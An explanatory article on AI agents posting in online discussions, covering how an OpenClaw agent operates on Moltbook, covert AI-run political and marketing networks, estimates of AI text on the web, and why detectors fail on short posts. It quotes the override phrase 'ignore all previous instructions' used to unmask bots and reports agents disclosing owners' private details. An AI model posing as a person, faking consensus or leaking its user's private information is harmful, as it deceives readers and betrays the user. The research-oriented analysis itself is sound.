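# What happens to online discourse when AI agents are ordinary participants

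## What is an AI participant in an online discussion?

An AI participant in an online discussion is an account whose posts, replies or votes come wholly or partly from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Automated accounts are about as old as social media, but for most of that time they could do little more than repeat a fixed message or share someone else's. Models that write fluent text removed that limit. In 2026, AI systems take part on the same sites as people, and many are not labeled as AI, though some are.

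Ng's (2026) Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis, *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, describes a social media platform as having four parts. Users control three of them (the users themselves, the content they post and the relationships between them), and the platform controls the fourth, its algorithm. This algorithm, usually called the recommender, decides which posts each user sees and in what order. Recommenders rely on engagement, which means measurable reactions to a post such as likes, replies and shares. An automated account that comments on a post therefore communicates with whoever reads the comment and also makes the recommender more likely to show the post to more people.

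### Bots, models and agents

A bot is an account or program that acts online automatically, whether simple or sophisticated. An account that posts the weather forecast every morning is a bot. Many researchers use the word only for harmful automation. Ng collects examples of such definitions, including "malicious automated agents", and objects that they confuse automation with one of its uses. The narrow definition also requires knowing an account's purpose before counting it as a bot, and outsiders can rarely see that purpose. It still has some appeal for a platform's security staff, who deal mainly with malicious bots.

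A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text that can write and hold a conversation. By itself, it produces text only in response to a prompt. An AI agent puts an LLM inside software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, with memory and the ability to act, for instance by posting or replying. An agent that posts by itself is always a bot, but a bot need not be an agent. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because some studies do not require agents to have memory. In *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of conversations between agents, an account counts as an agent's if an LLM-driven process generates its posts and comments and no person operates it directly. The forum agents in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) had no long-term memory. Memory is therefore better treated as a matter of degree.

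An AI-assisted post is one that a person publishes but a model has partly or wholly written or edited. An undisclosed agent is an AI agent whose account lets readers assume that a person is writing. Its posts can look exactly the same as AI-assisted ones, which a person at least chose to publish.

### One agent's cycle on a forum

The best-documented agents post on Moltbook, a Reddit-style site that opened in January 2026, where only AI agents can post and people watch. Most of these agents run on the same software, OpenClaw. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines that software to see what goes into each post. Someone could also use OpenClaw to run an agent that helps beginners with repairs on an ordinary cycling forum.

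A timer wakes the agent every 30 minutes to 4 hours, and it does nothing in between. When it wakes, the software assembles the text the model will work from, known as the context window. This contains general operating instructions, descriptions of the available tools, files that set out the agent's name and character, its long-term memory file, and rules of conduct. The agent's goal is written in these files. On Moltbook, the agent downloads the rules from the site every time it wakes. They rank answering replies first, then upvoting, then commenting, then writing new posts, and they include the instruction to "upvote generously".

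Then the agent browses. It opens a thread in which a beginner asks why a disc brake squeals, and the thread joins everything else in the context window. Dube and colleagues estimated that the fixed material for one representative agent, named Corvus, was about 25,300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a typical post of 200 tokens made up less than 0.8% of the model's input. They think this is why Moltbook's agents write so much about themselves. Topics about AI made up 10.4% of the site's topics but drew 21.3% of the posts.

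The model now runs once and produces a reply, which the software posts.

The agent receives the reaction the next time it runs. Suppose the beginner has replied that the advice did not work because the brake is hydraulic. That reply is now part of the agent's input, so the agent can apologise and suggest something else. *AI-Gram* (2026) documents a similar loop on an image-sharing network where every account is an agent. In each round, an agent's input includes its own recent posts and the responses it received.

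The agent may not retain the lesson. OpenClaw has three tiers of memory. The first is the working context of the session, which the software discards at the end of the cycle. The second is a daily file, which holds only what the agent explicitly writes there. The third is a long-term file that the agent reloads each time it wakes. Threads that the agent has only read go into the first tier and are lost, a limit that Dube and colleagues call "goldfish-horizon cognition" and attribute to the design of the software, not to the language model. So unless the agent in the example writes "ask what type of brake it is" into a file, next week's beginner may well get the same wrong answer.

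There is little evidence on how better memory affects an agent's posts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) compared four agents that differed only in their autonomy and in whether they kept their session logs. The agent with high autonomy and full memory had a question frequency of 18.56%, against 7.81% for the control agent. With only one agent per condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

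A scripted bot has no such loop. Its operator writes the text in advance and picks a trigger, perhaps a keyword or a time of day, and the program posts the same words no matter how anyone replies. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria in which one cluster of accounts posted identical narratives in very short succession. Scripts turn up even on Moltbook, where *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) records 118 posts with the same "Karma for Karma" slogan.

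The operators of an Israel-based network in Meta's report connected clusters of fake accounts to an AI platform, which wrote a new comment to fit each post. The network's main accounts posed as local news sources, activists and religious organisations in countries from France to Togo, and the clusters commented on their posts to increase their reach. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It doesn't mention any memory or planning by the commenting accounts, so they probably belong somewhere between a scripted bot and an agent.

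### Who controls the account, and whether it says so

Who controls the software matters more to a reader than how clever it is. AI participants fall into five kinds, based on control and disclosure.

| Participant | Who controls it | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Platform-run assistant | The company behind the platform or its AI partner | An AI, under its own name |
| Personal agent | A named user, who may or may not check each post | An AI that posts for that user |
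| Person posting AI-written text | The person who publishes it | Usually just the person |
| Hidden commercial account | A firm or its marketers | A customer or a hobbyist |
| Hidden political account | A state, a campaign or a firm for hire | A citizen, an activist or a local news page |

The clearest case of a platform-run assistant is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies publicly on the social network X when a user calls on it. *Asking Grok* (2026) covers 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies. Users posted 79.8% of the prompts in existing threads, mostly to get context or check a claim. The median reply got only 44 views and no likes.

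Personal agents, which post for a named user, do not always post what that user would have wanted. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared Moltbook agents with their owners' Twitter posts. Of 10,659 agents, 34.6% had disclosed something private about the owner. One agent wrote about the mental health treatment of its owner, a machine-learning researcher who had tweeted only twice, to share publications. Nearly half of the disclosing posts were negative or mocking about the owner.

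It is also not always clear that the agent is doing the posting, because on a site for agents, people can pose as agents. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, notes that people typically configure and oversee Moltbook's agents, and *The Moltbook Illusion* tries to separate the accounts that run by themselves from those a person steers.

People who post AI-written text under their own names are hard to identify individually, since most have no reason to mention it. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that X was testing a system to automatically tag posts that may be AI-generated, which it would have little need for if users disclosed this themselves. The category is also wide, ranging from people who had a chatbot fix their grammar to people who pasted in an answer without reading it.

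Marketers run hidden accounts on Reddit in the hope that AI chatbots will repeat the praise those accounts give to products. Reddit is among the sources that chatbots cite most because people regard it as a place for unfiltered opinion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a commentary piece, describes how a marketer can buy an old account and a handful of votes, then post something that reads as if a satisfied customer wrote it. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit's own AI tools remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. That figure includes all kinds of fake votes, so it doesn't show how many marketing accounts there are.

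The most striking example of hidden political accounts is Iranian. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes campaigns in which hundreds of AI agents opened fake accounts by themselves, posted false claims and coordinated their messages. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, tagged journalists and politicians, and drew nearly 80,000 followers. Meta describes what is almost certainly the same network, with 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts, about 79,400 followers on Instagram, and personas such as students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta.

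The two versions differ on how much the software did. The claim that agents handled every stage comes from unnamed officials and security researchers. Meta, which holds the records of the accounts, says that "operators" produced the content and that AI generated some of it. The network may have been a set of undisclosed agents or a group of people with good tools, and it deceived its followers in either case.

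Some accounts fit both of the last two kinds. Meta believes that the "Mother-Child" network worked for hire, and the Times traced another campaign to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm. They count as political accounts because of what they post, regardless of who pays for them.

### Why it matters that accounts are different people

Readers of a discussion thread assume, usually without noticing, that different accounts are different people. The thread's weight as evidence depends on that assumption. Suppose a complaint about a certain brake is twice as likely to appear if the brake is faulty as if it is sound. Ten complaints from ten unconnected riders then multiply the odds of a fault by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. If one rider wrote all ten, they multiply the odds by only 2. If a rival manufacturer wrote them, and would have written them about a sound brake too, they don't change the odds at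 all. Most people skimming a forum reason in roughly this way, though without doing the arithmetic.

One operator can use many hidden accounts to create synthetic consensus, an appearance of wide agreement among accounts that are not independent people. Meta caught another Iranian network, aimed at Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries, using fake accounts to comment on its own posts and make them look popular. Operators can also fake disagreement. According to the Times, IntelEye's accounts posted both for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, ahead of an election, which would have looked to a reader like a lively public quarrel.

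The assumption was never strictly true, since people kept spare accounts and firms paid for praise long before LLMs. Meta defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as networks that work together to mislead people using false identities, a definition that would also cover people typing every post themselves. With LLMs, one operator's ten complaints no longer have to sound alike, and with software like OpenClaw, the account behind each complaint can also answer follow-up questions.

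Ng argues that a single type of bot can do good or harm, and the same is true of AI agents. The cycling agent shows how little has to change. With a label on its profile, it gives free repair advice, though its memory is poor. If someone removes the label and adds a brand's name to its instructions, it still wakes, reads and replies in the same cycle, but beginners now get advertising presented as experience. If someone runs it from 500 accounts, beginners see what looks like a whole forum in agreement. Those accounts are an AI swarm if they keep lasting identities and adapt to responses.

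An AI participant can cause problems even when it is labelled and has a good purpose. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media in which AI-generated summaries improved the quality of users' comments. Users also engaged less with the threads, and their comments drifted towards the wording of the summary. The number of posts can also be a problem by itself. On Moltbook, where every participant is supposed to be an AI and nobody need be fooled, 10a Labs documented coordinated campaigns capable of thousands of posts in minutes, more than the people on a forum could read or answer.

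## How much online discussion already comes from AI?

Published figures for AI's share of the internet range from about 2% to more than half. Much of the spread arises because some researchers count requests for web pages, while others count accounts, published texts, or the posts that users see. A search engine's crawler requests pages but posts nothing, so it adds only to the traffic count. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum adds to the counts of AI text but is counted as human in the traffic and account figures.

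### Network traffic

The largest figures come from companies that route or protect web traffic. According to Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), bots produced 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Thales, which sells protection against bots, classes 40% of all traffic as "bad" bots and 13% as benign automation such as search engines. At Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, bots made 57.6% of requests in June 2026, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*, and 61.9% on 25 August, according to Fortune (2026).

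AI accounts for only part of bot traffic, although Fortune describes bots overtaking people as AI traffic overtaking human traffic. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) separates AI bots from other bots. AI bots averaged 4.2% of requests for web pages in 2025, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data*. That figure excludes Google's crawler, which collects pages for both search and AI training and is listed separately.

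Most bots also read pages, copy them or probe them for weaknesses rather than join conversations. The most common type of attack in the Thales data, at 29%, is general automation, which covers password guessing, vulnerability scanning and bulk copying. Of the AI traffic that Thales could identify, 85% came from crawlers gathering training data and 15% from programs that fetch something in response to a user's prompt. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of 2025 data from the security company Human Security, similarly reports that more than 95% of AI-driven traffic involved retail, media or travel, and that AI agents made up a tiny share of the total.

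Even for agents that do post, traffic would be a poor measure of how much they post. The cycling agent in the earlier example might load thirty threads to answer one, so a forum with a handful of such agents could have mostly automated requests but mostly human replies. Traffic figures can also understate AI activity, because some agents are hidden. Thales can identify only AI clients that declare themselves or trigger its security rules, and it believes a much larger portion goes unverified.

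### Accounts

Counting accounts comes closer to measuring who takes part, but the best-known estimates are old. Until Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, the company regularly told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of the daily users it could show ads to. Its staff reviewed random samples of those users by hand, with access to private data such as phone numbers. Meta has put fake accounts at roughly 3% to 5% of Facebook's monthly users in recent years. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol et al., 2017) used a classifier trained on public data to estimate that 9% to 15% of Twitter's active English-language accounts were bots.

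The two Twitter estimates use different definitions, so both could be roughly right. Twitter allowed openly automated accounts, so it did not count a weather bot as spam, although Varol and colleagues counted it as a bot. Twitter also left out accounts that could not see advertising, such as a script that posts without opening the app. Its reviewers had better data than outsiders, but the company had a commercial reason to prefer a low number. Musk disputed the 5% figure while trying to abandon his purchase of Twitter, then completed it before a court could rule.

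Both Twitter estimates predate ChatGPT, so the bots in them were mostly scripts. They are also estimates of the share of accounts, which can be very different from the share of posts because some accounts post much more than others. If 20 of a community's 1,000 accounts belong to agents, and each agent posts 50 times a day while each person posts once, the agents make up 2% of the accounts but write 1,000 of the 1,980 daily posts, just over half. Something like this already happens on a small scale. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) found that a small fraction of users often wrote much of the AI-generated text on Reddit.

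### Correcting for detector errors

Nearly every count of AI text depends on a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a model wrote a text. Detectors miss some AI texts and flag some human ones, and both errors affect a raw count of flagged texts. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of AI texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, *f*, is the share of human texts that it flags.

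Let *p* be the true share of AI texts. The detector flags a fraction *s* of those, and a fraction *f* of the remaining 1 − *p*, so:

flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

LinkedIn is a good worked example because it has a large archive of posts from before ChatGPT. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored nearly a million public posts with EditLens, an open detector that the company Pangram developed with other researchers. The posts dated from June 2025 to February 2026 and had at least 50 words. EditLens put 23.16% of them in its highest class, AI-generated. It also put 6.56% of posts from 2012 to 2022 in that class. Hardly anyone could have used AI to write those earlier posts, so 6.56% is a fair estimate of *f*.

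If the detector catches every AI post (*s* = 1), the true share is (0.2316 − 0.0656) / (1 − 0.0656), or about 18%. The share is about 20% if it catches 90% of AI posts, and about 26% if it catches 70%. The archive of old posts can't be used to estimate *s* because it contains no AI text.

The estimate of *f*, the share of human posts wrongly flagged as AI, may also be out of date. People who read a lot of chatbot output may start to write like it, and the mix of topics and languages on LinkedIn changes. If the detector now wrongly flags 10% of human posts, the true AI share falls to under 15%, assuming the detector catches every AI post.

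The definition of AI text matters even more. EditLens has four classes, and those between human-written and AI-generated cover edited text. It classified only 15.3% of the recent posts as human-written, against 41.9% of the old ones. Counting all the other classes as AI gives a flagged share of 84.7% and an *f* of 58.1%. With perfect sensitivity, the formula gives about 63%. This estimate is weak because the detector misclassified most of the human posts at this setting, and an *f* of 75% would reduce it to 39%. Still, far more people may have a chatbot polish their posts than have one write them.

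### Published text on the web

Two large studies in 2026 reached very different estimates of how many web pages contain AI text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay from August, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, from October, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August.

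Pew Research Center also reports a figure of 35% for pages published after ChatGPT's release. A higher share among new pages is expected, because no chatbot could have written the web's many old pages. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset. The 10% and 35% figures would be consistent if about a quarter of the pages in the July sample were published after ChatGPT's release.

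The gap between 10% and 24% has several possible causes, and sampling is a minor one. Both teams used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pew drew pages at random. Visokay and colleagues sampled domains in six tiers, based on how well other sites link to them, then weighted the results to represent the whole crawl. This gave them more data on rare kinds of pages, but they were estimating the same average as Pew.

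The two estimates differ more on English pages alone. Pew covered only English pages, while Visokay and colleagues covered every language. Their figure for AI text is 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages with no English, so the like-for-like comparison is 10% for Pew against 33% for Visokay and colleagues.

The definition of an eligible page could account for a good part of that. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which 58% of captured pages have. If that share is similar for English pages, and none of the excluded pages contained AI text, their 33% would be about 19% of all captured pages. The two teams also ran the same open Pangram detector at different settings. Visokay and colleagues' setting wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, while Pew's flagged around 1% of its own early pages. Pew's stricter setting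 probably misses more pages that a person wrote and a chatbot touched up.

Pew published the raw flagged share, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors with a statistical version of the formula above, using separate error rates for different kinds of page. On test sets outside its training data, the open Pangram model caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. With that sensitivity and an *f* of 1%, the formula raises Pew's 10% to only about 13%. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which rarely flags human text, and got similar overall shares.

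Neither number is clearly better. Pew's is probably too low, because it makes no allowance for missed AI text. The higher one depends heavily on the assumed detector sensitivity. Visokay and colleagues used a second detector, Binoculars, on English pages, but their fitted model implies that it flagged AI and human web pages at about the same rate, so it could not tell them apart. Their estimate therefore rests mostly on the open Pangram model. Their 95% interval, from 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow given these uncertainties.

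The studies agree much more closely on how the amount of AI text is changing and where it appears. Both found a steady rise since late 2022. Visokay and colleagues estimate the recent increase at 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 before 2025. Both studies also found more AI text on .com pages than on .edu or .gov pages. In the October study, the shares were 29.5% for .com and about 6% each for .edu and .gov.

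Most of the growth has been on sites that few people link to. In the least connected tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% in the most connected tier, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The two least connected tiers contain 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the increase since 2021. A reader who mostly visits well-known sites therefore sees a smaller share of AI text than the overall average.

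Studies of new material find higher shares still. Graphite, a search-marketing company, classified 49.9% of new articles in early 2026 as primarily AI-generated, and found that the share had stayed near half for five quarters. Even if that share stays flat, the AI-generated share of all articles can keep growing, because new articles join an archive that is mostly older and written by people.

None of these three studies measured discussion. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login, many large social platforms block it, and the 500-character rule removes individual comments. When a comment thread is included, the detector scores the whole thread as one document.

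### What users see

The most direct data on social media comes from Pangram's browser extension, which scans posts as a user scrolls past them. Between April and June 2026, it scanned 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words on five platforms for users who had agreed to share their results. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the share that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated.

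| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Longer posts were more likely to be AI-generated everywhere except on Substack. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that another 22.9% of X's long articles mixed human and AI writing. On Reddit, AI wrote 11.6% of thread-opening posts, but people wrote 98.1% of the replies. Replies made up 72% of what the extension scanned there, so the overall AI share on Reddit was only 4.4%.

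Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits when AI text looks like a large problem. Its commercial partners include Substack, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Substack had the lowest share of AI text among long posts. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* notes that Pangram used to advertise with the outlet.

The company says that its detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. Outside evidence mostly supports this. Visokay and colleagues ran a newer version on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. Social media posts could be harder to classify. If the detector wrongly flagged 6.56% of human posts, as the open model did on LinkedIn, the estimate for long LinkedIn posts would fall only slightly, from 41% to about 37%, but Reddit's 3% for shorter posts would fall to zero.

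The choice of users is a bigger problem than the detector. People who install an AI detector are not typical, and Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the data is probably a "lower bound" because such people tend to block AI posters. That is plausible, but they may also follow more writers and technology workers than most people do, which could raise or lower the share. The data also covers only the posts these users came across, and Pangram counted each post once, whether one user saw it or a thousand did. The figures therefore describe the range of posts in people's feeds better than the time people spend reading AI text.

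Samples from the same platform can give very different estimates. The corrected 18% to 20% for LinkedIn comes from a commercial database of public posts and counts only the detector's highest class. The average post in it was well under 250 words, so Pangram's 30% for shorter posts is the nearest comparison. PPC Land also cites an analysis by Originality.ai, another detection company, that found 53.7% of long LinkedIn posts "likely AI". The 3,368 posts came from 99 influential profiles, whose owners may be the heaviest users of AI writing tools. Researchers at Rutgers University are studying feeds on X and LinkedIn with recruited participants, which should help with the problem of who takes part. But the university's *Social AI Feed Detector* sends each post to Pangram, so it will share any errors in that detector.

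Academic measurements of Reddit also find little AI text. La Cava and colleagues studied 51 large communities from 2022 to 2024 and found only marginal amounts, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities in some months. The share of AI comments reached 8.46% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.33% in r/askscience that July. Communities devoted to discussion had the least, and r/politics peaked at 1.28%. The study used a deliberately strict method, counting a comment as AI only when the detector gave at least a 99% probability and keeping only long comments, 9.0 million of the original 38.1 million. Its figures are therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

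*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) covers 223,775 comments in 149 communities. AI-written comments did not accumulate faster in communities where people ask for information than in comparison communities. This does not rule out an overall increase, because an equal rise in both groups would give the same result. The main detector could reliably recognise comments from only one model, GPT-4o.

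Such low levels are close to the limit of what detectors can measure. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) flagged around 1.3% of Reddit posts in most of 2022, using a detector with a 1.70% false positive rate on that site. The formula then gives a negative share, which means there was too little AI text to measure. Other sites showed a clear rise. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the flagged share went from 1.77% to 37% on Medium and from 2.06% to 39% on Quora.

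### AI-written text and autonomous agents

These text figures all combine AI-assisted posts with posts by agents, but the pattern across platforms suggests that most of the AI text comes from people using AI assistance. AI text is most common on LinkedIn, where people post under their real names and the company for years offered an AI writing tool in the posting box. It is rarest in Reddit replies, where accounts are anonymous and an undisclosed agent could blend in more easily. Pangram thinks Reddit's spam rules remove many accounts that generate replies automatically, so the low share may partly reflect moderation.

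Traffic data can't reliably identify the agents that take part in discussions. An agent that uses an ordinary browser can pass as a person, and AI agents that identify themselves mostly do other things, such as shopping. The platform's own records of login devices, the timing of activity and the program that submitted each post would help most, but outsiders don't have them.

Agents are also likely to write replies. Moltbook's rules prioritize them, and a hidden agent trying to influence a conversation has good reason to do the same. Most detectors need at least 50 words, and many replies are shorter. An agent that writes one-line comments through a normal browser would be missing from every text-based estimate above and counted as a person in the traffic data.

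## Can anyone tell an AI participant from a person?

The answer depends mostly on how much of a participant's activity a checker can see. The best detectors recognise about 97% of long texts written entirely by a model, and they almost never flag a person's text by mistake. But a single short reply contains too little text for them to judge reliably, and an agent in a discussion is most likely to write short replies. Finding such an agent usually requires looking at everything the account has done, or at several accounts together.

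### Human readers

People try to spot AI writing by its wording, its tone and their own idea of how a chatbot sounds. Researchers test them by mixing human and AI texts and asking whether a person or an AI wrote each one, so someone who guesses at random gets about half right.

Most people do little better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviewers who suspect a book of being AI-written, summarises earlier research in which 4,600 participants across six experiments judged AI-written self-descriptions correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But people who use LLMs for their own writing every day recognise AI non-fiction with high accuracy. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes one study of conversations in which participants reached 85% accuracy, but they knew beforehand that their partner might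 be a chatbot, a warning that readers of an ordinary thread don't get.

Without a warning, people tend to assume that a person wrote what they are reading. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of posts that a model had altered. They did worst on posts that the model had only refined, identifying 38.7%. Missing those is arguably a minor error, since a person had written the original.

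Conversation gives readers more evidence of whether a participant is an AI, though it may not help them much. In *Sleeper Social Bots*, Doshi, Novacic and colleagues (2024) put college students on a private social network for 20 minutes with five researchers and five GPT-4 bots with distinct personalities. The students failed to identify the bots. The demonstration was small, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

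*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day test in which 86 active participants used a simulated platform where 80 of the 305 accounts were bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread a message without getting suspended. Each day participants reported the accounts they suspected, and nobody told them whether they were right.

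The researchers scored these reports with F1, which combines the share of reported accounts that are bots with the share of bots that people reported. A perfect score is 1. Men scored 0.454 and women 0.435. Someone who reported all 305 accounts would score about 0.42, if all 80 bots count. The differences between other groups deserve little weight because they are hard to reconcile with the scores for men and women. The 72 participants with a master's degree or higher scored 0.068, although they were most of the sample. Combining people's reports with a detector's predictions worked better than using either alone, so a platform can learn something from user reports even if most users are poor judges.

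Some users test a suspicious account by replying with "ignore all previous instructions" and a harmless request, hoping that a model will obey. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) describes the best-known example, an unverified screenshot in which an account with a Russian flag stops arguing about Ukraine and supplies a cupcake recipe. A recipe is decent evidence of a bot, although a person might post one as a joke. A confused or angry answer is much weaker evidence of a person, because a model can resist the instruction. Day and colleagues warn that as models improve, a failed challenge could make a bot look authentic.

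### Text classifiers

A text classifier uses only the words. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others, including Pangram's, learn the difference from large collections of human and AI examples.

General-purpose models can now also detect AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, giving them only the text and a short prompt. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. General-purpose models have improved quickly. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged 55% of the prose correctly, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

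These documents averaged 751 words and were mostly essays, news, fiction, web text and academic writing. Forum comments are much harder to classify. Accuracy also falls when a person and a model both worked on a text. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the leading models were right 77% to 81% of the time. Some of those errors are reasonable, because the datasets include texts where the model changed only about 2% of the words.

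*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested the AI detector Pangram on scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. However, it labelled 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences as fully human, and the rate depended strongly on which model had rewritten them. According to The Decoder, Pangram reports catching 98.83% of AI texts that had been run through a tool to disguise them. These results can both be true because the disguised texts were written by AI from the start, while the rewritten abstracts were originally written by people.

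Detection also depends on the language of the text. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the AI-generated texts in a non-English set, about twice the share that the company's open model caught.

Even a perfect classifier of AI-written text would not identify agents, because an undisclosed agent's posts can look exactly like those a person wrote with AI help. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) describes a similar case in which two researchers end up with identical wording, although one accepted a model's argument without checking it and the other worked the argument out in a long exchange with the model.

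### Why short posts defeat text classifiers

The AI detector Pangram gives no verdict on texts under 50 words, because a short post doesn't contain enough clues. Pangram (2025) uses the example of "delve", which appears nearly 15 times more often in AI writing than in human writing. Anyone might use the word once, so a detector has to add up many such weak clues.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how quickly this goes wrong. Many detectors give each token a score and take the average. Averages over few tokens scatter more widely: if the text is a quarter as long, the standard deviation of its average score doubles. Suppose a company sets its threshold so that 1% of human texts of length *n*₀ exceed it. The threshold then lies 2.33 standard deviations above the human average. For texts a quarter as long, the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above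 it, and 12.2% of human texts exceed it. In general:

false positive rate at length *n* = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(*n*/*n*₀))

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. The formula assumes that the average human score doesn't change with length.

With a higher threshold for short texts, a detector wrongly flags fewer people as AI but misses more AI text. Janga and Zhan measured both effects for Binoculars, an open detector, with a target of 5% false positives.

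| Length in tokens | Human texts flagged, using the threshold for 200 tokens | AI texts caught, using a new threshold for each length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% |

At 10 tokens, the corrected detector caught 10.5% of AI texts, compared with 5% for flagging texts at random. A second detector erred in the opposite direction because its scores for human texts shifted with length, and the fixed threshold flagged only 1.0% of 10-token human texts. Even with a new threshold, it caught only 3.7% of AI texts of that length. A watermark, a hidden pattern put into AI output so that software can recognise it later, also needs a certain length of text to be detectable.

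Trained classifiers handle short posts better, at least on text similar to their training data. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had two models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained classifiers on the real and imitated messages. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Their strongest classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150.

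### The theoretical limit, and the value of many posts

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to every detector, however clever:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the distributions of AI and human text are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At any threshold, a detector's sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Plotting the highest possible sensitivity at every false positive rate gives a curve, and the area under it is the most any detector can achieve. That area is 0.5 + TV − TV²/2, or 0.68 when TV is 0.2.

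Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, and their estimates of it did. Later evidence from long texts is more encouraging. A detector can catch 97% of AI texts and flag almost no human ones only if TV is at least about 0.97, so the AI and human documents that Desai and colleagues studied must still differ greatly. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, examined 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a network for AI accounts only, and found that the posts grew easier to distinguish from human ones over a year. But those agents had no reason to write like people, as a hidden agent would.

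The limit also depends on whether a detector judges one text or many. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that unless the distributions of human and AI text are identical, TV for a collection of texts approaches 1 as the collection grows.

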